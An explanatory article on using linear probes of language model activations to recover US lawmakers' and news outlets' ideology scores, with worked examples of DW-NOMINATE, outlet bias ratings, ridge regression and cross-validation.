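# Linear probes that recover politicians' and news outlets' ideological positions from language model activations

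## What is being recovered, and how a linear probe recovers it

A linear probe is a simple regression that predicts a known property of an input from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carry information about where politicians and news outlets stand between left and right. They choose politicians or outlets with published ideology scores, give the model a short prompt containing each name, record the activations, and check whether a weighted sum of them reproduces the published scores.

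The central study, *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025), covers members of the US Congress. Suppose a prompt asks for a statement by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, and ends with the words "said that", just before the model would start to write the statement. At that point, one small component of the model, an attention head, has produced 128 numbers. Multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the products gives an estimate of how conservative Paul's voting record is, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The same 128 weights, applied to the numbers from a prompt naming Elizabeth Warren, give an estimate for her. The prompt mentions neither party nor votes, so any difference between the two estimates comes from the senators' names and what the model learned to associate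 with them in training.

The probe predicts an estimate of a politician's ideology, because nobody can observe ideology directly. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) explains that political scientists infer it from observable behaviour, such as roll-call votes, the words of floor speeches or the links a politician shares. DW-NOMINATE, the scale used for Paul, is based on roll-call votes. A successful probe therefore recovers a published summary of behaviour, and the information it uses could be voting, party membership, reputation or anything else that correlates with the score.

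### From a prompt to 128 numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three models in the study, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and so has the later Llama 3.1 8B. Both represent each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers (the "hidden size"). The vector starts out as a fixed entry for the token, and every layer then adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update in a form that simplifies to:

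residual stream after layer ℓ = residual stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately, while attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer adds the outputs of both to the residual stream, so after layer 20 the stream is the starting vector plus forty contributions. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and gives a higher probability of coming next to tokens that match more closely.

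Each of the 32 attention heads projects the 4,096 numbers at every token down to 128, which is 4,096 divided by 32. The head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, turns these relevances into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the tokens' 128-number vectors. Kim and colleagues record the resulting 128 numbers before another matrix expands them back to 4,096 and the model adds them to the residual stream.

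Activations at the word "that" can contain information about a senator because attention heads carry it forward from the tokens of the name. The word is the same in every prompt and starts from the same vector, so any difference between Paul and Warren at that position came through those heads.

An activation is any such vector, taken at a given layer and token. Researchers choose which ones to probe. Kim and colleagues fit a separate probe to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat (32 layers of 32 heads). Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, probed the full 4,096-number residual stream at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B as the model processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The vectors for just the last token of each tweet took up about 50 gigabytes.

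### A probe with two numbers and four politicians

A linear probe predicts the score ŷ from the activation x with a list of weights θ:

ŷ = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈

Some versions add a constant. The language model stays frozen, and only the probe's weights θ are fitted, usually by ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

The whole procedure fits on a page if the activation has only two numbers. The example uses four invented politicians, two Democrats (Adams and Clark) and two Republicans (Baker and Davis).

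| Politician | Activation x | Published score | Prediction when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (D) | (2, 1) | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Baker (R) | (1, 3) | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Clark (D) | (3, 2) | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Davis (R) | (1, 2) | +0.3 | +0.2 |

If we fit the probe to Adams and Baker only, the weights must satisfy 2θ₁ + θ₂ = −0.5 and θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 0.5, so θ = (−0.4, 0.3). These weights give 3 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.3 = −0.6 for Clark and 1 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 for Davis. Both predictions have the correct sign, and they differ from the published scores by 0.2 for Clark and 0.1 for Davis.

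The weight vector is also a direction in activation space, called the probe direction. Moving an activation along (−0.4, 0.3) raises the prediction, while moving it at right angles, say by (3, 4), leaves it unchanged because 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.3 = 0. The probe therefore sorts politicians only by how far their activations lie along this direction, which is called the projection. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) uses this projection as a partisan score for text. Positive values mean Republican-leaning, and the average was 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones.

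### Measuring success

The perfect fit for Adams and Baker is not evidence that the probe works. With two weights and two politicians, some pair of weights would fit any scores perfectly, even if the two scores were swapped. Only the predictions for Clark and Davis test the probe, because their scores were held out, meaning they were not used to choose the weights. Fitting the probe to Clark and Davis instead gives θ = (−0.35, 0.325), and these weights produce the held-out predictions for Adams and Baker in the table. Kim and colleagues faced a less extreme version of the same problem. They split 552 lawmakers in half, so each fit used 276 lawmakers to choose 128 weights. With only about two lawmakers per weight, much of the fit could still be accidental.

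Most of the studies summarise held-out predictions with the Spearman correlation, ρ, which compares two rank orders. In the toy case, the published order from most liberal to most conservative is Adams, Clark, Davis, Baker, and the predicted order is Clark, Adams, Davis, Baker. Adams and Clark are each one place off. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)), where d is the difference in rank for each politician and n is the number of politicians, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed order. Only the order matters, so dividing every prediction by ten would leave ρ at 0.8. For comparison, the best single head in Llama-2-7b-chat reached 0.854.

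When the label is a party rather than a position on a scale, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The toy data contain four Republican–Democrat pairs, and the Republican has the higher prediction in all four, so the AUC is 1. If Davis's prediction were −0.5, below Adams's but still above Clark's, three of the four pairs would be in the correct order and the AUC would be 0.75.

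The toy probe separates the parties perfectly but puts the two Democrats in the wrong order. That mistake doesn't affect the AUC for party. It does lower Spearman's ρ, but most of the remaining 0.8 comes from the gap between the parties, a problem that also occurs with real lawmakers.

### Why the readout is linear

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, but a good score may then reflect what the probe has learned itself rather than what is accessible in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model, then repeated the exercise with a random label assigned to each word, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. The small neural network was barely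 more accurate than the linear probe on the real task (97.3% against 97.2%) but much more accurate on the random labels (92.8% against 71.2%), so its extra flexibility added almost nothing except capacity to memorise.

Even the linear probe memorised a lot in the experiment, which was possible because the same words appeared in training and testing. Memorising names helps much less when the probe is tested on held-out lawmakers, whose names it did not see in training. A probe, even a linear one, can still rely on a correlate of ideology rather than ideology itself.

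A second reason to prefer a weighted sum is that the components of a language model also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. If a linear probe can extract some information, the next layer could therefore pick it up in one step.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probing is based on the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are stored this way, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false as stated. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, for instance, and the numbers they use in addition along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample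 can be counted among the features that are stored differently. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to specify which feature, model, location and set of inputs the claim covers. The choice of feature can make a large difference. In a model trained on move records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A weak result for an ideology scale could likewise mean that the model sorts politicians along a different dimension from the one political scientists defined.

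Kim and colleagues adopt a testable version, in which a linear probe predicts the concept accurately and a more flexible probe does no better. Lee and colleagues include Kim and colleagues' study among the examples that support it.

A probe can read ideology correctly without pointing in the direction along which the model stores it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector along which a feature enters the activation from the vector that reads it out. In the toy case, suppose ideology enters along (−1, 2) and seniority along (3, 4). Adams's activation (2, 1) is then −0.5 times the ideology vector plus 0.5 times the seniority vector. The probe (−0.4, 0.3) reads off the −0.5 exactly because it is at right angles to the seniority vector, although it does not point along (−1, 2). The difference matters for interventions, which often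 use the probe direction to change ideology. Adding the probe vector to Adams's activation to make the model more conservative would raise ideology by 0.25 but also lower seniority by 0.05.

Garg and colleagues also prove that a model needs more dimensions when every feature must be linearly readable. The number of dimensions then grows roughly with k², where k is the number of features active at once, but only with k when any decoding method is allowed.

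Neither condition shows that the model uses the information. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. Determining whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the activations.

### What the studies are for

One aim is to find out what language models have learned about political actors. Asking them directly works to a degree. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) derived positions for US senators from a model's answers and used them to predict how people perceive the senators' ideology. In the regressions, the model's positions added predictive power to DW-NOMINATE scores, but the scores added nothing significant to the model's positions. Both results also held within each party.

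A model's answer shows only what it puts into words. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B for the party of a tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time, while a probe on its layer-18 activations reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.935. The contrast is less stark than it looks because accuracy and AUC are different measures, many of the tweets had no political content, and the probe was trained on labelled tweets while the model was given no examples. Still, a gap this large is a fair reason to examine the model's activations.

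Another aim is to monitor the slant of a text while the model generates it. A trained probe can do this because it gives a score at every token. Kim and colleagues propose this as an auditing tool, since multiple-choice political questionnaires may miss leanings that appear only in free-form answers.

The third is measurement where no votes exist. News outlets and candidates who have yet to win a seat don't cast roll-call votes. If a probe fitted to lawmakers also placed outlets correctly, it could supply scores that the usual methods cannot. But these scores would be most useful where there is nothing to check them against.

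Linear probing requires open weights, meaning that the developer has released the model's parameters, so a researcher can run the model and record its activations. A model available only through a company's interface returns text but not the activations needed to fit a probe. Kim and colleagues, Tam, and Nourji therefore ran their main experiments on open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Nourji's *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to the European Parliament.

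## Choosing the ideology scale the probe must predict

A probe learns to reproduce whatever scores it is trained on, including their errors, so the choice of scale determines what a high correlation means. Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE for lawmakers and bias ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media for news outlets. Several other scales exist for both, and the scales mostly agree on which side of the spectrum a politician or outlet falls on, but agree much less on the order within each side.

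### How DW-NOMINATE turns votes into positions

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed DW-NOMINATE (Dynamic Weighted Nominal Three-step Estimation) in the 1980s, and Voteview, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, now publishes the scores. Voteview's *About the project* compares the scores to a road map on which lawmakers with similar voting records are close together.

The input is a table with a row for each lawmaker and a column for each roll-call vote. Each cell records whether the lawmaker voted yea, voted nay or did not vote. The method does not use party membership, speeches or the text of the bill. It gives every lawmaker a point on the map, called an ideal point, and gives every roll call two points, one for the policy that follows if the yeas win and one for the policy if the nays win. Lawmakers usually vote for the outcome nearer to their ideal point.

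One or two dimensions are enough because politicians' positions on different issues are correlated. *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a member of Congress who favours a higher minimum wage and universal health care. That member probably also supports higher taxes and lower defence spending, so a single position on the scale predicts votes on all four issues.

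Voteview's *The NOMINATE Model* sets out the formula. On a map with one dimension, the value (utility) of an outcome to a lawmaker at distance d from it is

u = β × exp(−d²/2)

and the probability of a yea vote is

P(yea) = Φ(u_yea − u_nay)

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference in utility into a probability. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half. The constant β sets how closely votes follow positions rather than chance. With two dimensions, d² becomes d₁² + w²d₂², where w is the weight of the second dimension. Lewis, McCarty and colleagues (2016), in *Weekly Update of "Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores*, estimated β at 7.69 and w at 0.415. Since 0.415² is 0.17, a gap on the second dimension counts about a sixth as much as an equal gap on the first, once both are squared.

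Take an invented bill with the yea outcome at −0.5 and the nay outcome at +0.3, and ignore the second dimension.

| Lawmaker | Distance to yea | Distance to nay | u_yea | u_nay | P(yea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat at −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.65 | 6.02 | Φ(1.63) = 95% |
| Republican at +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4.66 | 7.54 | Φ(−2.87) = 0.2% |

A lawmaker at −0.1, halfway between the outcomes, would vote yea half the time. This midpoint is the vote's cutpoint (a cutting line when the map has two dimensions). The votes determine the cutpoint well but the two outcome points poorly, so Lewis and colleagues advise caution with the outcome points and consider the cutting line safe to use.

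The votes are known and the positions are not, so the estimation uses the formula to search for the positions that make the observed votes most probable. Poole and colleagues describe how W-NOMINATE, a version for a single Congress, does this in three steps. It estimates the positions of the votes while holding the lawmakers' positions fixed, then the lawmakers' positions while holding those of the votes fixed, then β and the dimension weights. It repeats these steps until each set of positions correlates at 0.99 or better with the set from the previous round. By default it drops votes in which the losing side got less than 2.5%, because near-unanimous votes contain little information about lawmakers' positions. The direction of the scale is arbitrary, so the researcher names a member, usually a conservative, whose position must be positive.

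Distances between lawmakers are inferred from votes that their estimated positions fail to predict. If every member left of a vote's cutpoint voted one way and every member right of it voted the other, the votes would show the order of the members but not how far apart they are. Votes on which a party stays united show almost nothing about the order within it. A Democrat's position relative to other Democrats therefore depends heavily on the minority of votes that split the party, and the best-known errors in the scores arise from those votes.

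The map fits the votes well. The 2016 release covered 93,727 usable roll calls and 12,046 legislators since 1789, and the map correctly classified 87.4% of about 17.5 million votes. It made 63% fewer errors than a rule that always predicts the winning side. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2009) estimated the standard errors in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in DW-NOMINATE Ideal Point Estimates* at 1% to 4% of the range of the scores, or 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1.

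### What the first dimension means

The estimation doesn't name its dimensions, so researchers name them afterwards by looking at members' positions and at which votes divide the two ends. In *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015) interpret the first dimension as conflict over government intervention in the economy in most periods, and as liberal versus conservative in the modern era. The second dimension separated North from South over slavery before the Civil War, and over civil rights from the late 1930s to the mid-1970s. It lost most of its importance after 1980, and in recent Congresses a nearly one-dimensional map classifies 90% or more of votes correctly.

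Kim and colleagues use only the first dimension, which is reasonable for the 116th Congress (2019–2021), but calling it "ideology" is still an interpretation. O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, discuss the objection that researchers who start with a measurement method and then give its output a familiar name have not shown that the name fits. The first dimension is the line that best predicts who votes with whom, so anything that regularly leads members to vote together, including party discipline, contributes to it.

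### Comparing members across chambers and years

A 2019 Senate vote and a 2009 House vote have no lawmakers in common, so placing them on one scale requires legislators who connect them. Members who serve in several Congresses connect the years, and 650 legislators who served in both chambers connect the House and the Senate. Kim and colleagues need both links because their 552 people include 449 House members and delegates, 102 senators and the president.

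The links work only if the connecting members' positions stay fixed or change in a way the model allows. The versions of NOMINATE differ mainly in what they assume about whether and how those positions change.

| Version | Movement over a career | Comparisons it allows |
|---|---|---|
| W-NOMINATE | None, since it covers one Congress | Within one chamber and one Congress |
| DW-NOMINATE, linear model | Along a straight line, one step per Congress | Across Congresses, within one chamber |
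| Common Space scores | None: one position per career | Across Congresses and chambers |
| Nokken-Poole | A new position in every Congress | One member at different times |

Voteview's *Data* (2021) describes the site's main score, the one most researchers download, as a single fixed position per career, despite the word "dynamic" in its name. A politician who switches parties can receive a new identification number and with it a second score.

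Fixing the positions reduces accuracy only slightly. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, compared the joint scaling with separate scalings that let members' positions change linearly over time. The joint version classified 87.2% of votes correctly, against 87.8% for the House alone and 86.1% for the Senate alone. Comparisons over long periods are riskier, and Voteview's *Description of NOMINATE Data* (2004) recommends them only between Congresses in the same stable two-party period.

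Nokken-Poole scores let a member's position change most freely from one Congress to the next. The procedure first fits the fixed-career model. It then keeps the positions of the votes from that model and estimates each member's position separately in each Congress (Voteview, *One Congress at a Time DW-NOMINATE (Nokken-Poole)*, 2015). The drawback is that each score is based on two years of votes instead of a whole career.

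The fixed scores still change between downloads, because new votes affect the estimate for a member's whole career. Voteview's *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* notes that the site updates its data live as Congress votes. A probing study should therefore state the name of the scale and the version and date of its scores.

### Four progressives who score as moderates

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, known as "the Squad", entered the House in 2019. They are on the left edge of the Democratic Party, but their DW-NOMINATE scores place them near the party's middle. *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) ranks the 58 scored first-term House Democrats of the 116th Congress from most to least liberal.

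| Rank | Member | First-dimension score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sylvia Garcia | −0.771 |
| 3 | Lauren Underwood | −0.594 |
| 17 | Ayanna Pressley | −0.373 |
| 20 | Elissa Slotkin | −0.368 |
| 29 | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | −0.330 |
| 33 | Ilhan Omar | −0.296 |
| 34 | Rashida Tlaib | −0.290 |
| 50 | Abigail Spanberger | −0.196 |
| 57 | Jared Golden | −0.105 |
| 58 | Ben McAdams | −0.069 |

Lewis traces the result to 13 roll calls on which all four voted no and the model gave them, on average, less than a 40% chance of doing so. The most important was on a 2019 emergency spending bill that included money for the southern border. The four were the only Democrats to oppose it, along with all but three Republicans. The vote data don't include reasons, so they don't distinguish opposition from the left and from the right.

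The invented bill from the worked example shows why a few such votes matter so much. A member at −0.7 would have a 0.2% probability of voting nay. At −0.3 the probability is 13%, about 65 times as high, so a single nay pulls the estimate strongly to the right. Loyal votes pull it back only weakly, because a yea is likely at both positions (99.8% and 87%). It would take about 30 loyal votes on bills like this one to offset one defection, and more on bills with a cutpoint further to the right, where the probability of a yea is close to 100% at both positions.

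When Lewis first wrote the explanation in 2019, the four were expected to drift back to the left as they cast more votes with other progressives. In the January 2026 scores, they still rank between 17th and 34th.

The second dimension keeps some of the lost information. CNN (2019) said it separated insiders (+1) from outsiders (−1) in recent years, and used it to show how the four differed from their colleagues. A probe that predicts only the first dimension cannot use this information.

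*Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) tried to correct the error instead. Its model assumes that when at least 90% of the majority party votes yea, a member of that party may vote nay in protest despite preferring the bill to the status quo. The model estimates how often each member does this and gives less weight to votes that look like protests. For the 117th Congress (2021–2023), a standard model ranked the Squad, by then six members, between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. With the correction, they took six of the seven most liberal places. Jared Golden also broke with the party but remained the most moderate Democrat, because his defections fit a conservative pattern across many bills.

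Scores based on campaign donations also support the correction. Among majority-party members, they correlated more strongly with the adjusted scores than with the standard ones in 20 of 21 Congresses. Fowler and Lewis also found that no combination of extra dimensions reproduced the adjusted scores. However, their standard scores come from an item response theory model, a type also used to score school tests, rather than from NOMINATE. The correction changes NOMINATE scores less because NOMINATE's curved utility function handles extremists' protest votes somewhat better.

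This anomaly can lower a probe's score for a placement that most observers would call correct. A language model learns about Omar mostly from text, and most of that text describes her as a left-wing Democrat. Suppose a probe places Omar to the left of Underwood, Slotkin, Spanberger and Golden and puts those four in the published order. Omar moves from third place to first, Underwood and Slotkin each drop one place, and the Spearman correlation with the published ranking is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7 instead of 1. A handful of such cases hardly changes the correlation across hundreds of lawmakers, but they matter more when the comparison covers only Democrats.

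The problem also mostly affects the majority party, because protest votes come almost entirely from its members. When Fowler and Lewis also allowed for protest votes by minority members of the 117th Congress, the resulting ranking correlated with the original at above 0.999. Democrats controlled the House in the 116th Congress, so the House Republicans in Kim and colleagues' data probably have more reliable labels than the House Democrats. In years when Republicans hold the majority, their labels are probably the less reliable ones. In January 2023, a group of conservative Republicans repeatedly voted against Kevin McCarthy for Speaker, and a standard model that includes those votes makes them look more moderate than they are.

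### The gap between the parties

Errors of this kind are small compared with the gap between the parties. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) measures that gap as the Republicans' average score minus the Democrats'. It was 0.786 in the House of 1879. Carroll and colleagues found that the House of 2013–2014 was the most polarised since the end of Reconstruction in the 1870s, which implies a gap of about 0.8 or more on a scale two units long.

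Differences within a party are much smaller. The 58 first-term Democrats in Lewis's list have an average score of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a gap of 0.8 is about six times their standard deviation. This comparison is rough, because many of them won competitive districts in 2018 and they are not typical of the whole party. In the middle of the list, 18 members, from Pressley to Tlaib, fall within 0.083 of each other. Since the standard errors are 0.02 or more, the exact order of those 18 is partly noise, and no probe could be expected to reproduce it.

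A predictor given only each lawmaker's party can therefore get much of the overall order right, so later studies compare probes with a party-only baseline.

### Other scales for politicians

Campaign-finance scores, or CFscores, place candidates by who gives them money, so candidates who share many donors end up close together. The scores don't require voting records, so they also cover challengers who have never held office. Previous studies found only a weak correlation between CFscores and roll-call scores within each party, and many researchers concluded that CFscores were less reliable. Fowler and Lewis's results weaken that conclusion, since part of the disagreement disappears once the roll-call scores account for protest votes.

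Text-based ideal points place politicians by their choice of words in speeches and tweets. Their closeness to the text a language model is trained on is an advantage, but it also means a probe might predict them well only because the model has learned how each politician talks. They also seem to work better for Democrats. O'Hagan and Schein report an earlier finding that tweets distinguish among Democrats better than among Republicans, and they saw the same pattern when they prompted GPT-3.5 to score senators' tweets. The pattern for Republicans emerged only after they told the model to explain its reasoning before giving a score.

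O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 directly for the positions of senators in the 114th Congress (2015–2017), and its answers correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE, CFscores and text-based ideal points when both parties were pooled. This is weak evidence that the three scales measure the same thing, because all of them separate Democrats from Republicans.

### How outlets get their ratings

Most scores for news outlets come from people who read, watch or listen to samples of the outlets' content. Vanessa Otero, the founder of Ad Fontes Media, rated the first outlets alone. According to the company's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, she later trained politically mixed teams to reduce the effect of personal bias. Three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, now rate each article or episode in a live video call. Ad Fontes Media says each analyst gives a reliability score and a bias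 score, such as "40, −12", where negative bias means left. They then see each other's scores and try to resolve their differences. If they still disagree widely, a second panel rates the item.

Otero wrote in Poynter, a journalism publication, that analysts from all sides reach highly consistent scores. That claim is hard to assess because the analysts discuss their ratings before settling on them, which makes their final scores agree more than their initial judgments did.

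Ad Fontes Media's *White Paper* (2021) defines the categories on its bias axis by the policy positions of current US elected officials. The ratings therefore refer to the same people whose votes produce DW-NOMINATE, which gives a probe trained on lawmakers a fair chance of transferring to outlets. But the scale shifts when officials' positions shift, so a rating from 2019 and one from 2025 may not be comparable.

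An outlet's score is an average over its rated items, so very different outlets can have the same score. Ad Fontes explained in Poynter (2023) why the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* appeared closer to the middle of its chart than *The Wall Street Journal*. Analysts found little bias in most of the *Journal*'s articles, but several with a strong right-wing bias moved the newspaper's average to the right. The podcast had strongly right-wing and strongly left-wing episodes that partly cancelled out. For this reason, the company labels the middle of its chart "middle or balanced bias" rather than "centrist".

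AllSides, another rating company, asks each member of a panel to score an outlet between −6 and +6 and takes a weighted average. Each panel has six to nine members, drawn equally from the left, centre and right, who judge only the outlet's content, not who owns or funds it. AllSides also runs blind surveys of ordinary Americans. In a newer procedure, six reviewers independently rate the same sample of headlines and articles. Independent ratings are more useful for research because their spread shows how much the reviewers disagree.

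It is less clear how well the companies agree with each other. Media Bias Fact Check, a third rating site, says in its review *Ad Fontes Media* that the Ad Fontes chart is generally "within the ballpark" of its own ratings, explaining that sources the chart places on the right or left usually belong there. This suggests that the two sites usually agree on which side an outlet belongs to, but not that they would put ten left-leaning outlets in the same order, which a correlation within one side would test.

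Academic measures rely less on a panel's overall impression. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the phrases in newspapers with those that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress, so a newspaper that says "death tax" where others say "estate tax" scores as more Republican. This links the scale directly to lawmakers, but it measures vocabulary, and a newspaper can use a party's phrases while quoting or criticising it. Ceren Budak and colleagues recruited online workers to judge whether individual articles were favourable or unfavourable to each party. This separates the direction of the coverage from its vocabulary, but requires many human judgements for each outlet.

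### Matching the scale to the question

DW-NOMINATE is the natural first choice for lawmakers. It covers every member with enough votes, puts both chambers on one scale, has known standard errors and makes results comparable with decades of political science research. Kim and colleagues picked the 116th Congress partly because it ended well before Llama-2's training data cutoff of September 2022.

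Their prompt, however, asks what each politician said "in 2019", while a fixed career score also reflects votes from other years, possibly including some the model could not have read about. Nokken-Poole scores for the 116th Congress fit the prompt better. They would not solve the Squad problem and could make it worse, because they depend on the Congress in which the 13 votes took place. CFscores are the better label for candidates without a voting record, and text-based ideal points are better for studies of political language.

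A researcher could compare a probe's predictions for House Democrats with both the standard scores and Fowler and Lewis's adjusted scores. If the predictions matched the adjusted scores more closely, that would suggest the model has learned the members' reputations or stated positions. A closer match with the standard scores would suggest that it has learned something about their actual votes, including protest votes.

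For outlets, Ad Fontes has the advantage of a scale that refers to elected officials, and AllSides has the advantage of some reviewers who work independently. Gentzkow and Shapiro's measure suits studies of wording, and Budak and colleagues' measure suits studies of how coverage treats each party. If a probe's ranking of outlets agrees with two of these scales that use different methods, the result is unlikely to come from the habits of one company's panel.

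## Collecting activations and fitting the probe

Kim and colleagues ran one prompt for each of the 552 people in their data, recorded the output of every attention head at the end of the prompt, and fitted a separate regression to each head. In all three models they tested, predictions from the best single head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the DW-NOMINATE scores. The procedure is easy to repeat, but its results depend on where researchers read the activations, how strongly the regression penalises large weights, and how they pick the head to report.

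### One prompt per lawmaker

Ten of the 552 people, eight in the House and two in the Senate, are in the data because seats changed hands during the term. Members who joined late have short voting records, so their scores are less certain than most.

Each prompt is formatted as a conversation with a chatbot. The user's turn is "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States", and the researchers begin the assistant's turn with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". Only the name changes between prompts. The researchers need only the activations the model computes while processing the prompt, so one pass per lawmaker is enough and the model never generates the statement.

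Nourji, who repeated the experiment with the same template, specifies that the activations come from the last token of the prompt. At each layer, the outputs of the 32 attention heads form a vector of 4,096 numbers, just before a matrix mixes them into the residual stream. A short program can copy this vector and split it into 32 pieces of 128 numbers, one per head. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, so each lawmaker yields 1,024 pieces. All lawmakers together yield about 72 million numbers, or 145 megabytes at two bytes per number. Tam's last-token vectors for tweets take up roughly 350 times as much space.

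The other two models are Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, a version of Llama-2 further trained on conversations. Both also have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each gets 1,024 probes. Vicuna is not an independent test of the result, since it retains most of what Llama-2 learned. Four of its ten best heads are also among Llama-2's ten best.

### Ridge regression and the choice of λ

For each head, ridge regression looks for the 128 weights θ that minimise

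Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₁₂₈²)

where yᵢ is the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker i and xᵢ is the head's activation for that lawmaker. The first term is the squared prediction error, added up over the lawmakers in the training data. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary regression. The solution has a closed form,

θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

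where X has one row per lawmaker and I is the identity matrix, so fitting a probe means solving 128 equations with 128 unknowns.

The earlier example of four invented politicians shows what the penalty does. The probe again trains on Adams and Baker and predicts the positions of Clark and Davis.

| | Published score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights θ | | (−0.40, 0.30) | (−0.26, 0.21) |
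| Adams (training) | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Baker (training) | +0.5 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Clark (held out) | −0.4 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Davis (held out) | +0.3 | +0.20 | +0.16 |

The penalty worsens the fit to the training data, but it cuts the total squared error on the held-out politicians from 0.05 to 0.02. A penalty won't reduce held-out error with every dataset, but it tends to when there are few examples per weight or when the numbers in the activation are strongly correlated with each other. Ordinary regression can then give two nearly identical numbers large weights of opposite sign, which cancel out in the training data but not for a new lawmaker. The penalty discourages such solutions because it grows with the size of the weights.

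Kim and colleagues tried seven values of λ and recorded the best head's held-out Spearman correlation for each.

| λ | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| 0.001 | 0.835 | 0.816 | 0.842 |
| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.845 |
| 0.1 | 0.848 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.856 |
| 1,000 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.845 |

They chose a penalty of λ = 1, which gives the highest correlation for Llama-2 and Mistral and nearly the highest for Vicuna. Using some penalty raises the correlation by about 0.03, but its exact size hardly matters. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1,000, no model's correlation varies by more than 0.017.

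The scores in the table vary little with λ, partly because a large λ shrinks the predictions, and shrinking alone does not affect Spearman's correlation. The strength of a given λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If another model's activations were ten times larger, λ = 1 would penalise its probe a hundred times less. Nourji kept λ = 1 for two newer models, which is fairly safe given how little the scores vary, although trying several values again takes very little compute.

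As λ grows, the probe direction approaches Xᵀy, the sum of all activations weighted by the lawmakers' scores. For two groups of equal size with scores of −1 and +1, this points the same way as the difference between the groups' average activations. When Tam tested that direction on tweets, it separated the parties with an AUC of 0.715 at layer 18, against 0.945 for a trained probe. This gap doesn't show that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, as Tam concludes, because the trained probe is also a single direction. More likely, the difference in averages also picks up other variation between tweets, such as topic, and training finds weights that cancel it. Garg and colleagues draw this distinction between the vector along which a feature enters the activation and the vector that reads it out.

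### Testing each half of Congress on the other

Kim and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation to get a held-out prediction for every lawmaker. They fitted each probe on a random half of the lawmakers, used it to predict the scores of the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two Spearman correlations. With seven values of λ, this comes to 14,336 small regressions per model.

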